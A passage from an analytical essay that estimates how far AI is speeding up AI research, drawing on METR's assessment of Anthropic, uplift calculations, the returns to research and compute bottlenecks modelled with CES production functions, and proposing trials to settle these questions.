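Here β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times more code they now produce per hour of coding. As in the model of weak links, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to g^β. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally between coding and other work.

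People may spend more or less time on coding once it gets faster, so g can't be observed directly. The table shows g calculated from the total amount of code, using Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise, and also a fourfold rise in case half of the code adds nothing useful.

| Rise in useful code | Time spent coding before AI | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
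| 8 times | 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 8 times | 30% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 times | 50% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 times | 30% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

METR concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The table supports that if coding used to take up half their time and most of the new code is useful. The answer hardly depends on σ, whose value for AI research nobody knows. It depends much more on how researchers used to spend their time, which a survey could establish fairly cheaply.

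Anthropic's staff give a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The poll covered every kind of help from AI, so it may not match an estimate for coding alone. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of how AI affected their completion time were off by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had only just finished the tasks. Someone who last worked without AI a year ago has to imagine how long the work would take without it. Waiting for an agent may also feel easier than writing code, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

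Projects that nobody would have attempted without AI pose a different problem for estimating time saved. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because no one would have spent four years on it. The benefit is whatever the fixes were worth, which could be far less than four years' salary. For similar reasons, METR treated the time savings estimated from 5,305 of its staff's sessions with Claude's coding agent as only an upper bound.

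### A trial that could settle the size of the effect

A good trial must not ask people to give up AI, since that spoiled METR's second attempt. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two models instead. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

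The pilot shows that progress between two models released within months of each other can save people a lot of time. But making a program run faster is close to an ideal task for AI, because success is easy to measure. In a similar test without human help, Anthropic's models made the starting program three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The time saved on deciding what to research could be much smaller. The pilot also doesn't show how much faster people work with Opus 4.6 than without AI.

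To measure the effect on AI research, a company could randomly assign whole teams to work for several months with either its newest model or one from a year earlier. Teams would choose their projects before being assigned a model and get equal computing power for experiments. Judges who didn't know which model a team had used would assess the results, for example by how much training compute a new method saved. The comparison would include time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's work.

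The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the output of comparable teams typically varies by a factor of about 1.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% gain, the company would need roughly 60 teams in each group. To detect a doubling, it would need about ten. A leading company could run the smaller trial, which would be large enough to detect the uplift if it is close to what the company's staff report.

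No company will want to keep its best model from half its researchers for months. To shorten the wait, it could give teams each new model in random order over several weeks, although the shorter comparison would miss projects that take longer to produce results. Publishing the results may be harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A trial that reported only the ratio between the two groups, and not the methods they invented, would reveal much less.

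## Whether AI progress has already sped up

No AI company has published such a trial. The best available evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding it up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's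 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. News reports often left out the words "well-specified tasks". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, said the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

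Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is hidden but can't check it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

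### From test scores to a rate of progress

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic adapted for its own use, called AECI. Both versions rely on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different tests. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If k is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 20 points above it scores 88%. A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once.

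The scale is consistent only if some models have been tested on both the old, easy benchmarks and the new, hard ones. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The two sets of data overlap little, so AECI scores aren't comparable with the public index. A weak link between old and new benchmarks can also distort the trend. If the program overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, it also overestimates the ability of the newest models, and a steady rise can look like an acceleration.

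METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores since.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts for scatter around the lines but not for uncertainty about the method. The wider range comes from changing the method, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

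dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, tried several such changes in *dprkay's Shortform*, using an AI model to redraw METR's chart. The recent trend was about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15. But a year's gain of 29 points could also consist of 15 points of ordinary progress and a single jump of 14. Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger family than its Opus models, are an obvious candidate for the jump. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the pace afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69.

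So a jump may account for part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still be explained by a jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The finding of a lasting change therefore depends on scores that Anthropic produced itself, for models that nobody outside the company can test.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models for benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are the misleading ones.

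Even a perfect index would cover only tasks with clear answers. People often argue that faster progress on these tasks is what the feedback loop needs, because they make up much of AI research. This is reasonable for coding and optimisation, but it doesn't apply to choosing research directions or judging ideas, where models have been weakest. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

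### Causes other than AI

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, in an entry on METR's report in the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in this way until late 2025. The same new training method may have doubled each company's rate of improvement once, with Anthropic's doubling coming a year later.

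If so, including OpenAI's models raises the earlier pace and makes the recent acceleration look smaller, as METR found. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But it believes AI now accounts for most of the extra speed, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. On the public evidence alone, I think nostalgebraist's explanation is not much less plausible than METR's.

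Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned it. One called it the biggest cause, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

Some of the acceleration may also come from compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for testing ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain. If a fifth of the total is first set aside for other causes, as METR does, AI accounts for about 44%. An acceleration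 that needs ever more chips isn't self-sustaining, even if AI is also credited with the extra compute on the grounds that Anthropic would have had less use for it otherwise.

Data from OpenAI provide a partial check on a finding that otherwise comes from one company. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July and changed far more code, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so a large effect at one company should be visible at the other. The nearly flat number of experiments counts against a large effect, though not decisively, because AI could still help researchers choose better experiments if chips limit how many they can run.

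### A threshold at twice the pace

The exact figure has consequences for Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI research by AI be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes it already had.

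In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

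METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its May review, METR accepted the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which its November assessment investigated.

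### From double speed to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

She first separates software from chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth is the sum of two parts. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra speed:

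software speed-up = 1 + (P − 1)/s

P is the overall speed-up and s is software's share of the earlier progress. When P is 2, software progress became 3 times as fast if software supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If a new training method meant that each point required a smaller gain, software sped up by less.

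Research also needs compute to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays on its old trend, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a company needs a growing uplift to keep its new pace. If algorithms are now 50% more efficient than the old trend would have made them, and β in the research equation is 0.5, keeping the new pace takes 22% more research effort. That requires 50% more labour, because labour counts for half of the effort. Multiplying the earlier range of four to nine by 1.5 gives 6 to 13.5. Cotra settles on about 10, with much higher or lower values possible.

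The table changes one assumption at a time, before the allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption | Software speed-up | Researchers' uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: pace doubled, all due to AI; software was half of earlier progress; labour and research compute matter equally | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Software was two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 2.6 | 6.8 |
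| Pace rose 1.4 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Pace rose 3 times | 5.0 | 25 |
| Labour's exponent is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Labour's exponent is 0.3 | 3.0 | 39 |
| Research compute is twice its old trend | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to a time warp in which a researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and talking all sped up equally. This is different from giving each researcher nine assistants. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

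Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from their internal models. This seems to confirm the estimate, but METR's trials of programmers found that people judge their own time savings badly. METR's July calculation from code output supported an uplift of only two to three times, although it covered coding alone and models have improved since. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that researchers get ten days' work done in one has a reason to think that AI caused less of the acceleration, or that there was less acceleration.

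### What forecasters expected

Few people had predicted a doubling this soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. When Anthropic's staff claimed a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, Redwood Research asked the company, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whether its leaders believed the figure, and suggested that a third party run the surveys. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought far too fast.

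In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of that group, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's finding than by how many people it surprised, including people at METR. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

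These forecasts were too cautious if METR's estimate is right. But a total can start growing faster even when none of its parts does. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue increased. An index of the best models can speed up in a similar way when the lead passes from one company to another.

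### Why one fast year is not enough

METR's main estimate consists of two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, which is the pattern of a one-time speed-up. A self-sustaining acceleration would make the second line curve upwards, but that curve would be very hard to see over a single year.

A steady pace of 29 points a year and a pace that rises evenly from 22 to 36 over the year both produce a gain of 29 points, and the scores never differ by more than 1.75 points along the way. Pairs of Anthropic models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same model differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, so ordinary variation between versions could hide the difference. If both trends continued for a second year, the rising one would be 14 points ahead by the end. Late 2027 is therefore about the earliest that anyone could use scores like these to tell the two apart, unless the change in pace is much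 more abrupt.

There are hints that the speedup is growing. dprkay suspects that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain in capability speeds researchers up further, leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third step implies that even a steady pace requires the uplift to keep growing, to offset the discoveries already made.

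Some of the factors that sped up AI progress can't grow much further. Reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double again. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by token use each used at least $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If their use kept doubling every five weeks for another year, each would use more than $8 million of tokens a day at the same prices.

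Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links to judge what the past year has shown. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a bit stronger. He has learned little about the second, because compute could still cap progress at several times today's speed. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

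## Whether harder problems and scarce computing power stop the loop

A feedback loop that has doubled the pace of progress can still fade if each improvement takes more work than the last, or if researchers run short of chips to test their ideas on.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the rising difficulty of research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). From the early 1970s, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had also fallen in farming and medicine.

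The loop doesn't necessarily stop when ideas get harder to find, as they did in chip research. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The returns to research, r, were therefore around 5, far above the threshold of 1. In the American economy as a whole, r is about 0.32. AI research could resemble either case.

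### Estimating r for AI

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings per year. Researchers at Epoch AI collected OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing took up roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so research effort, weighted by spending, grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 0.96.

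The Epoch AI researchers don't trust this result. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly, and including that effort would raise r. They also tried counting published papers on language processing, which gave an r above 1. But that count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are part of today's language models but came largely from image recognition. For algorithmic efficiency they had only an average growth rate over several years, which could hide a recent acceleration. They concluded that r could lie on either side of 1. Davidson and Houlden use a similarly wide range in their simulation, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

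### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better model would have to help researchers for the loop to sustain itself. Their condition is:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. Each index point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

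They put the actual figure at about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By spring 2026, the company's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

That is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and research effort also includes compute, which doesn't quadruple when people work four times as fast. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles it, which is about 4% per point. However, the latest points matter most for what happens next, and they may have added more than the average. If the first eight points raised productivity by 40% and the next eight raised it to four times its original level, the later points would have added about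 14% each.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The table uses five estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected. It also uses their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
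| First stage of training, leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| First stage of training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, 9% is already enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew tenfold a year too, r would be back at 1.

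The calibration dates from September, two months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so the gain per point may have risen since. But even Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift doesn't clearly put the gain above the threshold of 15% per point. If labour counts for half, going from a fourfold to a tenfold uplift raises research effort by 58%. That would exceed the threshold only if Anthropic's models had improved by less than about three points in the meantime, and they probably improved by more.

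### Researchers without chips

Research effort depends on both labour and compute for experiments, and the loop's strength depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists often describe this with a formula called a CES production function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution σ from the model of weak links, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips caps the pace of progress.

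Davidson calculates this ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with α at 0.5 and compute fixed at 1. When ρ is −0.2, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the sum in brackets can't fall below 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 32. Progress could therefore never be more than about 30 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company ran.

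| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. The estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace. Researchers at Epoch AI used that figure to argue that an explosion driven by software alone could end early.

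Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. The data also don't cover the effect of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. And industries seem to replace one input with another more easily over the long run, because they have time to reorganise. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

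Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs. Sceptics reply that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs. Davidson answers that those runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

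This is good evidence that researchers can learn from small experiments. But companies were hiring quickly and buying more chips throughout that decade, so it doesn't show what happens when the number of chips stops growing.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below 30 implausible. This reasoning is nearly circular, because ρ is meant to predict the ceiling. On his estimate, scarce compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

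### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute are substitutes, companies should spend a larger share of their research budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. If they are complements, meaning companies need both, that share should fall.

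Whitfill and Wu found that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. That puts σ at 2.58, well above 1, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of a company's largest training run. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace these experiments with labour. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

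The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, however, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

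A wrong ratio would do no harm if it never changed. But keeping it constant also means that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, so the input that the second version is about never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their first version also has a problem, because its answer changes when they account for the size of training runs, and it shouldn't.

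If σ is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, the loop can accelerate only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If small experiments are good enough, better algorithms increase the number of experiments along with the number of AI researchers, so the loop can escape the bottleneck.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

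Companies may also need more chips to benefit from their discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. By extrapolation, they estimate that the Transformer is 352 times as efficient at 2023 training budgets.

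Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times at 2023 computing budgets, but less than 100 times in very small training runs. Two changes that become more valuable with scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla law's rebalancing of parameters and data, supplied 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. That gain is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters. But if it is even roughly right, much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress would not have happened without more chips.

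Past progress would then overstate r for a company that can't buy more chips. Davidson explains how to correct for this with an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have grown 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra chips, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the real efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

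Davidson expects the correction to be small. But if research effort tripled over the same year, the correction in his example would lower r from 1.1 to 0.83, and the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason for optimism. Companies that can keep buying chips have little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs, but they might find such methods if they could no longer buy more, as university laboratories already do to some extent. There is some evidence that progress is possible without extra compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) kept the training budget fixed and measured the gains in small models from newer text and newer designs. Together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for leading models but still substantial.

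Statements by Anthropic staff suggest that recent progress hasn't depended mainly on larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves and reveals three unreleased models").

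Outsiders had typically assumed that the training runs were larger. Since they estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing a model's capability with its training compute, they have probably underestimated recent algorithmic progress. Correcting for this would raise estimates of r, but Anthropic may still need more chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can keep its final training runs small while using more and more compute for the experiments behind them.

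OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause, because these are the models' losses before that stage of training. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs are all possible causes, but only the first two would help a company that couldn't add chips.

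### How fast companies can add chips

The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The two trends can't both continue for long, because if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the share of total capacity that one training run needs rises almost fivefold in five years. The small Claude training runs suggest that at least one leading company has already stopped increasing its training compute that fast.

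Money is another constraint. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending that began at 1% of world output would reach nearly all of it after five years. Growth in computing capacity therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy or the price of compute falls faster. The slowdown could come sooner, because AI companies pay for much of their expansion with outside investment, and investors could lose confidence.

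More chips also need more electricity. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, increasing computing capacity 3.3-fold annually would require about 2.4 times as much power each year. A company that used one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need more than 13 gigawatts three years later. Power stations and transmission lines may not keep up with such growth, even if chip factories can.

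Citing *The Economist*, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion. Developers may build elsewhere, so the number of cancellations overstates the computing capacity lost, but moving a project takes time.

Companies or governments could also limit progress deliberately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but argues that loss alone misses what models learn through reinforcement learning. Tadepalli argues that the importance of compute in research is a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.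 Such rules would work best if labour and compute are complements, because a company couldn't get around them by running more AI researchers.

### Experiments that could settle it

A company could estimate r more precisely by applying Davidson's correction, training a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. It would also have to publish how much it spends on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, which would provide part of this information. Repeating the calculation every year would show whether r is falling as the easy improvements run out.

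To measure the compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

But doubling the labour is too small a change to measure ρ. In the CES formula with equal weights, twice the labour raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if it is −0.4, a difference that no realistic trial could detect. With 100 times the labour, the pace rises tenfold if ρ is 0 and fourfold if it is −0.4. No company can hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial, but it can give some teams 100 times as many AI agents while keeping their compute for experiments fixed. The agents would have to be good enough to stand in for researchers, or the trial would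 measure their weaknesses instead of the effect of scarce chips.

A separate trial could test whether small experiments are enough to find better methods. Researchers would rank several dozen new methods using training runs a thousandth the size of a leading model's, then train larger models with a random selection of those methods. If the rankings held up, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep finding improvements through small experiments. If the methods that worked best in the larger models had looked mediocre in the small runs, the company would need more chips to find them.

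## Whether faster AI progress speeds up other technology

An AI company can use a better training method as soon as its researchers find it. Other fields gain from faster AI progress only if AI can do the work that holds them back, and that work varies widely. Volunteers with computers can check a mathematical proof in a day, while doctors may need years to find out whether a drug helps patients.

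### Mathematics and computer science

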